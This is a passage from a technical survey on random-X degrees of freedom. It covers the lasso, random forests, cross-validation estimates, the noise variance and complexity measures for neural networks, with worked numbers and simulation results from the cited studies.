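By the second equation, n(1 − λ/μ) is the expected number of nonzero coefficients, which agrees with the result of Zou and colleagues. The intrinsic version has the same formula as the emergent one, but μ and τ come from solving the equations again with every b set to zero. Unlike in ridge regression, the classical degrees of freedom depend on the true coefficients, because these coefficients affect how many features the lasso selects. Patil and colleagues extend the limits to other convex penalties that apply to each coefficient separately.

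When there are more features than observations, the lasso becomes the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients as λ goes to zero. Solving the equations for pure noise gives this interpolator 0.65n intrinsic degrees of freedom with 2n features, 0.58n with 3n and 0.49n with 10n, compared with 0.59n, 0.50n and 0.41n for ridgeless regression. The lasso interpolator is more sensitive to noise, probably because it concentrates the fit on n of the features instead of spreading it over all of them.

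Patil and colleagues also simulated the lasso with 200 observations of independent standard normal features. The true signal had the same variance as the noise and came from a subset of the features with equal coefficients. For each setting, they averaged results over 500 data sets, each with 1,000 test cases. They then compared the degrees of freedom with the average number of nonzero coefficients.

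In the first setting, 10 of the 30 features were relevant. The classical and intrinsic degrees of freedom both matched the lasso's number of nonzero coefficients at every penalty. The emergent degrees of freedom were considerably higher when the lasso kept only a few features, because leaving out relevant features added bias. Once the lasso kept slightly more than ten features, these included almost all the relevant ones, and the emergent version soon matched the other two. The authors call this setting somewhat idealistic, since uncorrelated features and plentiful data make the relevant features easy to identify.

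In the second setting, 100 of 300 features mattered. The classical version again matched the number of nonzero coefficients, but the intrinsic version fell further below it as the lasso kept more features. This fits the limit as the penalty vanishes, where the lasso keeps 200 features and has 200 classical degrees of freedom, but only about 147 intrinsic ones by the large-sample formula. The emergent version was above the number of nonzero coefficients until the lasso kept roughly 100 features, and below it after that. When the lasso kept roughly 100 features, it had found only about half of the relevant ones, so bias still contributed a good deal.

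The number of nonzero lasso coefficients approximates random-X complexity well when there are many observations and the lasso finds the relevant features. When there are more features than observations, it can overestimate or underestimate that complexity, depending on the penalty.

### Random forests

For random forests, Patil and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations of 50 mildly correlated features. The true mean was linear in the features, and its variance was four times that of the noise. As in the tree experiment, they increased complexity in two stages. They first grew a single tree until its training error was zero, then added trees while keeping the maximum number of leaves fixed.

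The random-X error fell at first, rose as the tree approached interpolation, and fell again as the forest grew. The classical degrees of freedom rose to 2,000 and stayed there. The intrinsic and emergent versions fell after the interpolation point and generally remained well below 2,000. The emergent version was much higher than the intrinsic one throughout, which makes sense because a tree can approximate a linear function only with steps.

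Every tree in the second stage fits the training data exactly, so the forest does too, and its emergent degrees of freedom had to fall when its prediction error fell. The intrinsic degrees of freedom are more informative here because they show that averaging trees makes the forest less sensitive to noise, even though each tree still reproduces all the noise at the training inputs. However many trees it has, the forest can't go below the interpolator floor of about 764 degrees of freedom for 2,000 observations.

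Adding trees doesn't always lower the random-X degrees of freedom. In a simulation by Allerbo and Schön with 20 observations and one feature, the degrees of freedom rose with the number of trees, while the effective parameters of Curth and colleagues fell. In this setup, there is only one feature to split on, so the trees differ only because each one trains on a resampled copy of the data. Each copy leaves out some of the original observations, so a single tree has a positive training error. Averaging lowers both this error and the error at new inputs, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily shrink. The effective parameters fall because they reflect only the variance at new inputs, which averaging reduces.

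### Comparing methods

Degrees of freedom are on the same scale for every method, so an analyst can compare those of a ridge regression with those of a forest. Patil and colleagues compared ridge regression, nearest neighbours and random forests on 200 observations of 100 features. They used two data sets, one with a linear true mean, which favours ridge regression, and one designed to favour forests.

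On the linear data, the best ridge regression was the most accurate model, but it had far more emergent degrees of freedom than the best nearest-neighbour predictor. On the other data, the best random forest was the most accurate, and it had far more emergent degrees of freedom than either of the other two models.

This is possible because degrees of freedom leave out the training error. Suppose one predictor has a training error of 0.2σ² and a random-X error of 1.4σ², and another has errors of 1.9σ² and 2.1σ². With 200 observations, the first has about 86 emergent degrees of freedom and the second about 19, but the first predicts much better. The second has fewer degrees of freedom because the gap between its two errors is smaller, even though both errors are large.

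Patil and colleagues then varied the sample size n from 100 to 1,000, tuning each method for accuracy at every size. On the linear data, ridge regression eventually had both the lowest error and fewer emergent degrees of freedom than nearest neighbours. When the linear model is correct and there is enough data, the bias and variance of ridge regression become small, so its training and prediction errors both approach σ². On the data that favoured forests, the forest did not have both the lowest error and the lowest degrees of freedom at any sample size. On both data sets, the emergent degrees of freedom of nearest neighbours changed little as a share of n.

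## Estimating random-X degrees of freedom from data

In a simulation, a researcher sets the noise variance σ² and can draw as many data sets as she needs. Luo and Zhu point out that she can then calculate the random-X optimism by averaging, even for a black-box model. With one real data set, an analyst has to estimate both the optimism and σ².

### The procedure

Patil and colleagues describe how to estimate the emergent version:

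1. Fit the model to all n observations and record its training error.
2. Estimate its random-X error by cross-validation or on a separate test set.
3. Subtract the training error from the random-X error.
4. Divide the difference by an estimate of σ².
5. Convert the result into degrees of freedom with the map from optimism to parameters.

Suppose that n = 200, the training error is 0.20 and the estimated random-X error is 1.40. The optimism is then 1.20. If σ² is 1, the normalised optimism is also 1.20, and

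d = ½ [639 − √(639² − 4 × 199 × 240)] ≈ 86

For the intrinsic version, the analyst repeats the steps with pure noise as the responses, using her estimate of σ² as its variance. The true mean is then zero everywhere, so the error at a new input is σ² plus the squared prediction. She therefore needs new inputs but not their responses. An estate agent, for example, could use houses that have never been sold. The analyst can also repeat the steps with many draws of noise and average the results.

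### The noise variance is the weak point

Patil and colleagues consider σ² at least as hard to estimate as the prediction error. If every input occurs only once, the data do not show directly whether a response is far from its prediction because of noise or because the model is wrong. The estimate matters a good deal in the example:

| Estimate of σ² | Normalised optimism | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
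| 0.80 | 1.50 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 86 |
| 1.25 | 0.96 | 74 |
| 1.40 | 0.86 | 68 |

In large samples, a 10% error in σ² changes the estimated degrees of freedom by at most about 3% of n. The effect is greatest when the normalised optimism is about 1.6, so this example is close to the worst case.

For least squares with p features, the usual estimate of σ² is RSS/(n − p), where RSS is the sum of squared errors on the training data. This estimate counts any bias as noise. In the earlier example of a regression on n/2 features with a nonlinear remainder as large as the noise, it averages 2σ². Using it lowers the normalised optimism from 3 to 1.5 and the emergent count from 0.70n to 0.50n, so the emergent count leaves out the bias it is meant to include.

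Patil and colleagues suggest estimating σ² by the random-X error of the best available model. No model can have a random-X error below σ², so this estimate is usually too high, which makes the estimated degrees of freedom too low. In the last row of the table, the model in the example is itself the best available, so its normalised optimism is 1 minus the ratio of its training error to its random-X error. This can't exceed 1, so the estimate for the best model is never more than 76 degrees of freedom with 200 observations. If the best model is an interpolator, the estimate is exactly 76, the minimum for interpolators, however badly the model predicts.

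The counts also depend on which other models the analyst has tried. If a colleague finds a model with an error of 1.10, the count for the original model rises from 68 to 81, even though that model hasn't changed.

The intrinsic count of a linear smoother avoids this problem, because its optimism on pure noise is proportional to σ² and the division cancels that factor. So does the count of any procedure whose predictions double when all the responses double, such as a tree with a fixed number of leaves. The lasso with a fixed penalty still has the problem, because it selects more features when the noise is larger.

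However, this makes the difference between the two versions very sensitive to σ². Suppose the model in the example is a linear smoother with 70 intrinsic degrees of freedom. The part due to bias is then 16 if σ² is 1, 30 if σ² is 0.80, and 4 if σ² is 1.25.

### The error estimate comes first

Patil and colleagues need an estimate of prediction error to calculate random-X degrees of freedom, whereas Mallows's Cp uses classical degrees of freedom to estimate prediction error.

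The emergent count can't help an analyst choose the most accurate model, because by the end of step 2 she has already estimated how well each one predicts. It only expresses the gap between the two errors as a number of parameters. The intrinsic count of a linear smoother is more useful here, because she can calculate it without the responses and convert it back into a penalty for variance.

### The number of folds

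K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K equal groups, or folds, and predicts each group from a fit to the others. These fits use fewer than n observations, so they tend to predict slightly worse than the full model, and the estimated optimism is too high. For a correct regression on 50 Gaussian features with 100 observations and σ² = 1, the expected errors are:

| Method | Expected error estimate | Resulting degrees of freedom |
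|---|---|---|
| True random-X error | 2.02 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.04 | 50.4 |
| Ten folds | 2.28 | 54.7 |
| Five folds | 2.72 | 61.1 |

With 90 features, each fit in ten-fold cross-validation would estimate 90 coefficients from 90 observations, which is where the error peaks. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, note that the bias does not vanish in large samples if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations and the number of folds stays fixed.

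For least squares, leave-one-out cross-validation is a better choice than five or ten folds, and it also takes the least computation. Rosset and Tibshirani report that systematic studies of least squares found higher variance with fewer folds, and they found the same in their own simulations. Some textbooks still recommend five or ten folds on the grounds that leave-one-out estimates have a high variance.

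### Estimates that need no refitting

For least squares and many other linear smoothers, the analyst can calculate every leave-one-out error from a single fit:

leave-one-out miss = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the leverage, the weight of yᵢ in its own fitted value. In the earlier example of a line fitted at the inputs 1, 2 and 4, the leverages were 10/14, 5/14 and 13/14. The formula therefore multiplies the three residuals by 3.5, 1.6 and 14.

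Generalised cross-validation, from the late 1970s, replaces each leverage with the average, p/n. In this example it multiplies every residual by 3. Its estimate of the error is

RSS/(n(1 − p/n)²)

Rosset and Tibshirani's RCp instead extends Mallows's Cp to new inputs. It adds the optimism of least squares with Gaussian features to the training error:

RCp = RSS/n + σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1))

This is unbiased if the features are Gaussian and the linear model is correct. Substituting RSS/(n − p) for σ² gives

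RSS(n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1))

which is the Sp criterion that Tukey, Hocking and others studied in the 1960s and 1970s. In large samples it agrees with generalised cross-validation. With 100 observations, 50 features and a training error of 0.50, RCp and Sp both give 2.02 if σ² is 1, and generalised cross-validation gives 2.00.

Estimates of prediction error are more variable when σ² is unknown. RCp, which requires σ², adds a constant to the training error and so has the same variance. Generalised cross-validation does not require σ², but when p is half of n it multiplies the training error by 4, which multiplies the variance by 16.

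RCp omits excess bias, while Sp includes it by accident, because it scales up any bias in the residuals. When p = n/2, this amounts to setting the excess bias to three times the bias at the training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani see no reason for this relationship to hold in general, though it does hold if the part of the true mean that the model does not capture acts like noise.

RCp⁺ estimates the excess bias directly. It starts from the leave-one-out error, subtracts the variance that this error contains for the observed inputs, and adds the theoretical variance for Gaussian inputs. It therefore needs a known σ² and well-behaved inputs.

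Rosset and Tibshirani compared these estimates with leave-one-out cross-validation on simulated data with 100 observations, averaging over 5,000 repetitions. With 50 features and a correct linear model, the mean squared error of RCp was three to five times lower than that of the other methods, even when the features had heavy tails. When the true mean was nonlinear, RCp's error was up to ten times higher than leave-one-out's. RCp⁺ improved on leave-one-out by only 0.1% to 0.7% for normal and uniform features, and Sp did slightly better.

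But Sp failed in a setting with ten normal features and an extremely nonlinear true mean, probably because that mean, again a sum of absolute values, is hardest to fit at the inputs with the highest leverage. Unlike leave-one-out, Sp does not give extra weight to the residuals at those inputs. A gain of less than 1% hardly justifies the assumptions behind RCp⁺, so leave-one-out seems the best default.

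RCp and Sp are also useless for step 2 of the procedure, because both assume the answer the analyst is trying to find. If she uses RCp as her error estimate, the normalised optimism is always p/n + p/(n − p − 1), which the map turns into exactly p degrees of freedom whatever the responses are. The same happens with Sp if she estimates σ² by RSS/(n − p). Leave-one-out doesn't assume p degrees of freedom, so it can reveal a count above p.

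### Near the interpolation threshold

*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* develops an estimator that also works with more features than observations. The estimator is the sum of the training error, a leave-one-out estimate of the excess bias, and a penalty of 2σ²/n times the predictive model degrees of freedom. It is nearly the same as RCp⁺ when there are fewer features than observations. The leave-one-out formula divides zero by zero for ridgeless interpolators, so the estimator uses the limit of ridge regression as the ridge penalty goes to zero.

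The estimator equals the leave-one-out error plus an adjustment for the difference in variance between fits to n and n − 1 observations. This adjustment is usually negligible, but not when p is close to n. For a correct regression with 50 observations and 45 Gaussian features, the leave-one-out error averages 16σ², while the true error is 12.25σ². The adjustment removes the difference of 3.75σ² on average, but it varies enormously between data sets because it depends on 1/(1 − hᵢ), and some leverages hᵢ are close to one. The estimated excess bias can be so negative that the estimated prediction error falls below zero.

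Luan, Lee and Zhu correct this by replacing negative estimates of the excess bias with zero. They tested the corrected estimator on 500 simulated data sets with 50 observations and up to 120 features. Near the threshold, it had a slight upward bias but a much lower mean squared error than leave-one-out. Elsewhere the two were very close.

They also used it to choose features for predicting cancer mortality in US counties, with 22 candidate features and 1,000 random splits of the data. The following values are the test error of the selected model divided by that of the best model size, averaged over the splits:

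| Criterion | 150 training counties | 40 training counties |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimator | 1.075 | 1.172 |
| Mallows's Cp | 1.108 | 1.473 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.078 | 1.351 |
| Five folds | 1.075 | 1.290 |
| Akaike's criterion | 1.110 | 2.063 |
| Bayesian criterion | 1.045 | 1.301 |

With 40 counties, the criteria designed for fixed inputs did worst and the corrected estimator did best. But the comparison favours the corrected estimator, because Luan, Lee and Zhu used 598 further counties to estimate the noise variance and the features' covariance matrix, neither of which cross-validation uses. With 150 counties, the Bayesian information criterion did best.

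### What cross-validation estimates

Bates and colleagues prove that when a linear model is fitted by least squares, the model is correct and the noise is normal, the cross-validation estimate of error is statistically independent of the fitted model's own error, given the inputs. Cross-validation therefore doesn't estimate the error of that particular fitted model.

The fitted model's error depends on the data only through the estimated coefficients. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, because adding a linear function of the features to the responses changes each prediction by as much as the corresponding response, so the errors stay the same. In this setting, the coefficients and residuals of least squares are independent. A cross-validation estimate computed from new responses at the same inputs would therefore be just as informative about the fitted model's error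 as the original estimate.

Cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets. Bates and colleagues show that Cp and RCp do too, as does splitting the data into training and test sets if the analyst then refits the model on all the data.

Cross-validation estimates prediction error averaged over training sets. Random-X optimism is also an average over training sets, so cross-validation is suited to estimating random-X degrees of freedom. A large separate test set would measure the error of one fitted model, which can differ from that average and matters more to someone about to deploy that model.

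The estimate still has a substantial sampling error. If the prediction errors in the worked example are roughly normal, the usual formula gives the average of 200 squared errors a standard error of about 0.14. Changing the average by one standard error in either direction, with the training error and σ² held fixed, moves the estimate from 86 to 79 or 93. The usual formula also understates the standard error, because it treats the errors as independent although every observation is used for both training and testing. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which measures the uncertainty by repeating cross-validation on many subsets of the data.

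### Comparing two models' counts

Comparing models can be much easier than evaluating a single model. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, a comment on Rosset and Tibshirani's work, splits the cross-validation error into three parts: the average squared noise in the data, the model's error around the true mean, and a cross term that averages zero.

The noise part of the cross-validation error is the same for every model. Its random variation shrinks like 1/√n, and Wager assumes that the model's own error shrinks faster than this but more slowly than 1/n. In large samples, the random variation in the noise part is therefore larger than the model's own error, and an analyst who knew σ² would estimate a model's error more accurately by reporting σ² than by cross-validating. But subtracting one model's cross-validation error from another's cancels the noise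 part, and the chance of picking the better model approaches one as n grows.

Wager illustrates this with 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,600 observations each. Random forests predicted better than boosting. The distributions of their cross-validation errors across data sets were almost indistinguishable, but when the two methods were compared within each data set, the forest's error was consistently lower.

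His assumptions do not cover regressions whose number of features grows in proportion to n. The regressions' own error stays large, so cross-validation does give some information about each one separately.

Whether the noise cancels when comparing degrees of freedom also depends on the training errors. A smooth model close to the true function has roughly the same average squared noise in its training error as in its cross-validation error, so the noise largely cancels in its optimism. An interpolator has no training error, so all of the noise remains in its optimism. Comparing the degrees of freedom of two smooth models, or of two interpolators, is therefore more reliable than comparing those of a smooth model and an interpolator. With 200 observations and σ² = 1, the average squared noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and a change of that size shifts the estimate for an interpolator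 with an error of 1.4 by about four degrees of freedom.

The best model's cross-validation error is biased, but an argument for dividing by it is that it contains the same noise as the interpolator's error, so most of the noise cancels in the ratio.

An error in σ² also matters less for comparisons. It can't change the order of the emergent counts, because the analyst divides every model's optimism by the same number and the map is increasing. It has only a modest effect on the differences between them. With 200 observations, two models with optimisms of 0.60 and 1.20 have 51 and 86 degrees of freedom if σ² is 1, 61 and 100 if it is 0.80, and 42 and 74 if it is 1.25. The counts vary by 19 and 26, but the difference between them stays between about 32 and 38.

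## What the measure says about generalisation in neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and training adjusts its parameters, the weights of the connections between units. Large networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well. Patil and colleagues cite this success as a motivation for their measure, but they test it on ridge regression, the lasso, nearest neighbours and random forests. Most of the evidence on networks comes from related measures.

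### The generalisation gap in units of parameters

Machine learning researchers call the difference between the error on new cases and the training error the generalisation gap. Its average over training sets is the random-X optimism, so in large samples

emergent degrees of freedom ≈ nω(gap/σ²)

Because the function ω is increasing, a network with a larger gap has more emergent degrees of freedom for a given n and σ². With 10,000 training examples and a noise variance of 1, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to 950 degrees of freedom and a gap of 0.5 to 2,190, regardless of how many parameters the network has. With 100,000 examples, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to 9,500, because least squares can then use ten times as many features before its gap reaches 0.2.

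The formula converts a model's gap into emergent degrees of freedom but does not predict the gap, so it would be circular to explain a network's small gap by its low emergent degrees of freedom. The conversion expresses the gaps of different models in a common unit, the number of features with which least squares would have as large a gap. A value of 950 means the same thing for a network, a forest and a ridge regression.

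The intrinsic version avoids this circularity because it replaces the real labels with noise. A network with few intrinsic degrees of freedom could still have a large gap on real data, so measurements could refute the claim that networks generalise well because they are insensitive to noise.

### The random-label experiments

In a well-known 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. Standard image-recognition networks fitted the random labels perfectly but could do no better than chance on new images. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks also fitted the training data, but classified most new images correctly.

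The architecture, the number of parameters and the training error were the same in both cases, so none of these could explain why the gaps were so different. A measure of everything the network could represent could not explain it either, because it was also the same in both cases.

Fitting noise perfectly does not settle the intrinsic degrees of freedom, though. Suppose that a network trained with squared error reproduces n draws of pure noise. Its training error is zero, and its error at a new input is σ² plus its squared prediction there, so

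intrinsic x = 1 + (mean squared prediction at new inputs)/σ²

The network has 0.41n intrinsic degrees of freedom if its mean squared prediction is 0.1σ², 0.59n if it is σ², and 0.91n if it is 10σ². Accuracy on new images could not have shown these differences in 2017, because every network scores about 10% on ten equally common random labels.

### Treating a trained network as a smoother

A linear smoother has the same variance on noise as on real data. This is not generally true of a network, which uses the responses to form its internal features.

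A small change in a neural network's parameters changes a prediction by approximately the gradient (the list of the prediction's slopes with respect to each parameter) times the change. In the special case where the gradients stay constant throughout training, the network is a linear regression that uses them as features, known as tangent-kernel regression. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) note in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* that theorists have proved the gradients constant for sufficiently wide networks in some settings, but that they generally vary in practice.

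Luo and Zhu compared linear regression, tangent-kernel regression and three-layer networks, using random-X optimism multiplied by n/(2σ²). Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, behaved differently from the kernel models. A formula for the tangent kernel's degrees of freedom therefore can't reliably replace measuring the network itself.

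Luo and Zhu's proof that optimism is never negative assumes that training minimises the training error, but they also point out that training a network may not reach that minimum. They suggest isolating the effect of the signal by subtracting the optimism on white noise from the optimism on the real responses, much as one might compare the emergent and intrinsic versions of the measure.

Jeffares and colleagues drop the assumption of constant gradients and make a fresh linear approximation at every training step. With squared error and a single output, each step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the current residuals. Each prediction therefore changes by a weighted sum of the training responses, minus a term that depends on the current predictions. Adding up the steps gives

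f̂(x) ≈ s(x)·y + c(x)

where s(x) is a list of weights on the training responses, and c(x) collects what remains of the network's random initial predictions. The effective parameters are n times the average sum of squared weights, as in Curth and colleagues' work on trees and regression.

The approximation is exact for a linear model, so a linear example can show how training adds complexity. Suppose that a model has two coefficients, training starts from zero, and each step removes 50% of the remaining error in one direction and 5% in the other. After ten steps, the fit has covered 99.9% of the distance to least squares in the first direction and 40% in the second. The number of effective parameters at the training inputs is the sum of the squares of these two shares, which is 1.16. After 100 steps it is 1.99, although the model still has two coefficients.

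For real networks, how accurate the approximation is depends on the size of the training steps. Jeffares and colleagues trained a network with layers of 200 units on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. With small learning rates, the approximation error was negligible, and it was orders of magnitude smaller than the error of a single linear approximation around the initial weights.

They then trained networks with one hidden layer (a layer between inputs and output) to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs. As they increased the number of units, the test error showed double descent. They also studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later starts to predict new cases well. In both phenomena, the unusual error curves coincided with a divergence between the effective parameters at the training inputs and those at the test inputs. Curth and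 colleagues had found the same pattern in simpler methods. It can't be detected by counting effective parameters at the training inputs alone.

The measure Jeffares and colleagues propose requires no test labels or retraining, but it does require computing gradients for every training and test example at every training step. They expect this to be prohibitive for very large networks without further approximations. The weights s(x) also depend on the training labels, because different labels would have led to different gradients during training. The sum of squared weights therefore only approximates the network's sensitivity to noise.

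### Flipping labels in small networks

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapted Ye's perturbation algorithm to networks with yes-or-no outcomes. Their networks had one hidden layer and a ridge penalty on the weights. In each round they flipped a few randomly chosen labels and refitted the network, until they had flipped every label once. After 100 rounds, they calculated the degrees of freedom from the slopes, as Ye did.

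Flipping might seem a crude replacement for a small perturbation, but for yes-or-no data it is exact if only one label changes at a time. If yᵢ equals 1 with probability μᵢ, then

Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) × (average ŷᵢ when yᵢ = 1 − average ŷᵢ when yᵢ = 0)

so the average effect of a flip is the covariance divided by the variance of the response, as in the classical definition. Hauenstein and colleagues had found that for some methods the estimate changed by a factor of two with the number of labels flipped at once. Zhou and Landsittel's estimates barely changed when they flipped between 0.5% and 10% of the labels.

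They compared the result with two counts based on the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed outcomes. The cross-validation count is the log-likelihood on the training data minus the log-likelihood on held-out data. The likelihood-ratio count is twice the average improvement in log-likelihood over a model that predicts a constant probability, when the inputs are irrelevant. In a standard regression with many observations, both are close to the number of coefficients, although the likelihood-ratio count leaves out the intercept.

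The following averages are for 200 observations whose outcomes were unrelated to the inputs, with ten hidden units and a weak penalty of 0.01:

| Inputs | Parameters | Label flipping | Cross-validation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 binary | 61 | 15.1 | 18.8 | 16.1 |
| 8 binary | 101 | 124 | 272 | 157 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 47.0 |
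| 4 continuous | 61 | 100 | 228 | 123 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178 | 404 | 219 |

Two binary inputs have four combinations, so the network can make at most four different predictions, however many parameters it has. With four binary inputs, the limit is 16. The label-flipping counts of 3.7 and 15.1 are close to these limits.

With eight continuous inputs, the network has more degrees of freedom than parameters. It has nearly memorised random labels, as the large image networks did in 2017. Its likelihood-ratio count is 219, and a perfect fit would give about 243. Yes-or-no labels are easier to reproduce than arbitrary numbers, because the predicted probability only has to be close to 1 for a yes and close to 0 for a no. Raising the penalty to 0.1 lowers the label-flipping count from 178 to 116 with eight continuous inputs, and from 39.1 to 6.6 with two.

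The difference between fixed-X and random-X error explains the high cross-validation counts better than continuous inputs do. Zhou and Landsittel attribute the counts to continuous inputs because they think such inputs make the fit more sensitive to changes in the training set, but the cross-validation count is also more than twice the label-flipping count in the row with eight binary inputs and no continuous ones. Label flipping measures influence at the training inputs, while cross-validation tests the network on held-out cases. With two or four binary inputs, nearly every held-out case has the same inputs as some training cases, so the two settings are almost the same. With eight binary inputs there are 256 combinations for 200 observations, and about half of the held-out cases have a combination that does not occur in the training data.

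The choice of loss also contributes. Label flipping uses predicted probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. The log-likelihood penalty for a confident wrong prediction has no upper limit, so an overfitted network can have a cross-validation count above the sample size.

This also bears on Zhou and Landsittel's main conclusion, that label flipping is robust to model misspecification and the likelihood-based counts are not. Their simulations with irrelevant inputs don't really test misspecification, because the true probability is constant and a network can represent a constant by setting its output weights to zero. The network does badly because it overfits, and the cross-validation count correctly reflects a very large gap in log-likelihood.

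Other simulations compared label-flipping counts for outcomes generated by a network of the same form as the fitted one with counts for outcomes unrelated to the inputs. With ten inputs, ten hidden units, a penalty of 0.01 and 1,000 observations, a real relationship between inputs and outcomes raised the count by 102, give or take 26. With 200 observations it raised the count by only 1.6, probably because the network almost memorises the labels either way. With three inputs, a penalty of 0.1 and 1,000 observations, it lowered the count by 6. These are classical counts, but they suggest that a network's response to pure noise can be a poor guide to its sensitivity on real data.

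Zhou and Landsittel used neural networks to predict low birth weight in real data on 189 births. With ten hidden units and a penalty of 0.01, the best network used only the mother's weight and her history of premature labour. It had 9.3 degrees of freedom by label flipping and 8.8 by cross-validation. A network with all eight predictors had 125 by label flipping and 270 by cross-validation, and its held-out log-likelihood was far worse than that of predicting the same probability for every birth.

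A model that predicts the same probability for every birth has 1 degree of freedom. Label flipping gave an estimate of 0.9. Cross-validation gave 0, because Zhou and Landsittel put nearly the same proportion of low-weight births in every fold, so leaving out a fold hardly changed the estimated probability.

### Counting directions in parameter space

Some measures of complexity start from the trained parameters. If moving the parameters in some direction leaves the loss unchanged, that direction arguably should not count towards the model's complexity. One such measure is the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move. The rank is the number of perpendicular directions in which the loss curves.

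*A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) examines this count in an idealised setting. A student network learns to imitate a fixed teacher network of the same design, so the best parameters are known. If the hidden units pass on their inputs unchanged, the rank equals the number of inputs. A network with 10 inputs and 50 such units has 550 parameters and a rank of 10. It can represent only linear functions of its 10 inputs, and least squares on those inputs also has 10 degrees of freedom.

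The rank still works as an effective number of parameters when the units apply a polynomial. But for the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, Couto and colleagues always found a full rank, so the count equalled the number of parameters. A direction with almost no curvature adds as much to the rank as any other. In the early 1990s David MacKay proposed a count that avoids this problem by adding up e/(e + α) over the eigenvalues e of the Hessian, where α is the strength of the penalty on the weights. For ridge regression, this is the formula for the classical degrees of freedom. Zhou and Landsittel warn that the Hessian of a large network takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable.

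The local learning coefficient can count a flat direction as a fraction of a parameter, where the Hessian rank counts it as zero. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Hessian does not have full rank. Near the trained parameters, the volume of parameter values whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^c as ε goes to zero, and the exponent c is the local learning coefficient. In a model with d parameters and a full-rank Hessian, c is d/2, so 2c can serve as a parameter count. A single parameter w counts as 1 if the loss is w² and as ½ if the loss is w⁴, although in the second case the Hessian rank is zero because the second derivative vanishes at the minimum.

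Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient without test data, by sampling parameters near the trained ones and measuring how much the training loss rises. In Watanabe's theory, c/n is the expected excess error of a Bayesian prediction, which averages over many parameter values. The gap between training and prediction error depends on a second quantity, the singular fluctuation, which equals d/2 only in ordinary models. So even in theory, the local learning coefficient does not measure the same thing as degrees of freedom.

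### The effective degree of the fitted function

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, ignore the parameters and measure how much the network's output bends between data points. They pick two inputs at random, move from one to the other in a straight line, and fit a polynomial to the network's output along the way. The polynomial is a sum of standard building blocks of increasing degree, the Chebyshev polynomials. The effective degree is

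Σₖ k|cₖ|

where cₖ is the coefficient of the block of degree k, averaged over many pairs of inputs. If t runs from 0 to 1 along the line, an output of t has an effective degree of 0.5 and an output of t² has 0.75. A normalised version divides by the sum of the |cₖ|, so that doubling the output leaves it unchanged. The calculation requires only the trained network and some inputs, without labels.

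Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings, and averaged three runs of each. The effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when the parameters move slightly, correlated less strongly, and the overall size of the parameters correlated negatively with the gap. For every measure they reported the version with the highest correlation, so 0.94 may be slightly too high.

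Zhang and colleagues also examined versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, that had been trained further on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The effective degree again correlated positively with the gap, while sharpness correlated negatively. They analysed each training recipe separately because the recipe changed both the typical gap and the scale of the measures. The same effective degree can therefore go with a small gap under one recipe and a large gap under another.

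Degrees of freedom, unlike the effective degree, have the same meaning for every recipe, but calculating them requires knowing the gap. The effective degree can rank similar networks before the gap is measured. Zhang and colleagues also added the effective degree to the training objective as a penalty, which improved generalisation on several kinds of task.

The correlation is still an empirical regularity, and it cannot hold for every procedure. A procedure that returns the same wildly oscillating function regardless of the data has a high effective degree but zero optimism.

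### Noise that a network stores and noise that it expresses

When labels are noisy, a network that fits them all (an interpolator) has memorised errors. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) distinguishes the noise that such a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new cases. He proves that every interpolator stores the same amount of label noise. In his main example, the best possible error rate is 15%. Each interpolator trained on 4,096 cases stores about 2,437 bits of label noise, but their error rates on new cases exceed 15% by 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points.

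The expressed information measures how unpredictable the model's prediction at a new input is when the model is retrained on fresh data. If every training set leads to the same prediction, it is zero. If 90% lead to one class and 10% to the other, it is 0.47 bits.

For squared error, Nikolaou shows that the variance is a limiting case of expressed information. This connects his distinction to random-X degrees of freedom. The normalised optimism of an interpolator is

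x = 1 + (bias² + variance)/σ²

where bias and variance are averages over new inputs. The 1 reflects the noise that the interpolator has stored, which removes σ² from its training error, and it produces the floor of 0.382n degrees of freedom. The variance reflects the noise that it expresses.

Nikolaou objects to explaining generalisation through the gap, because an interpolator's gap equals its test error, even if its predictions are as good as possible. He shows that two well-known bounds on the gap, both based on the information a trained model contains about its data, cannot be used to distinguish good interpolators from bad ones. This is a fair criticism of the bounds, but the exact gap can be used to distinguish good interpolators from bad ones. In large samples, an ideal interpolator has 0.38n emergent degrees of freedom and one-nearest-neighbour has at least 0.59n.

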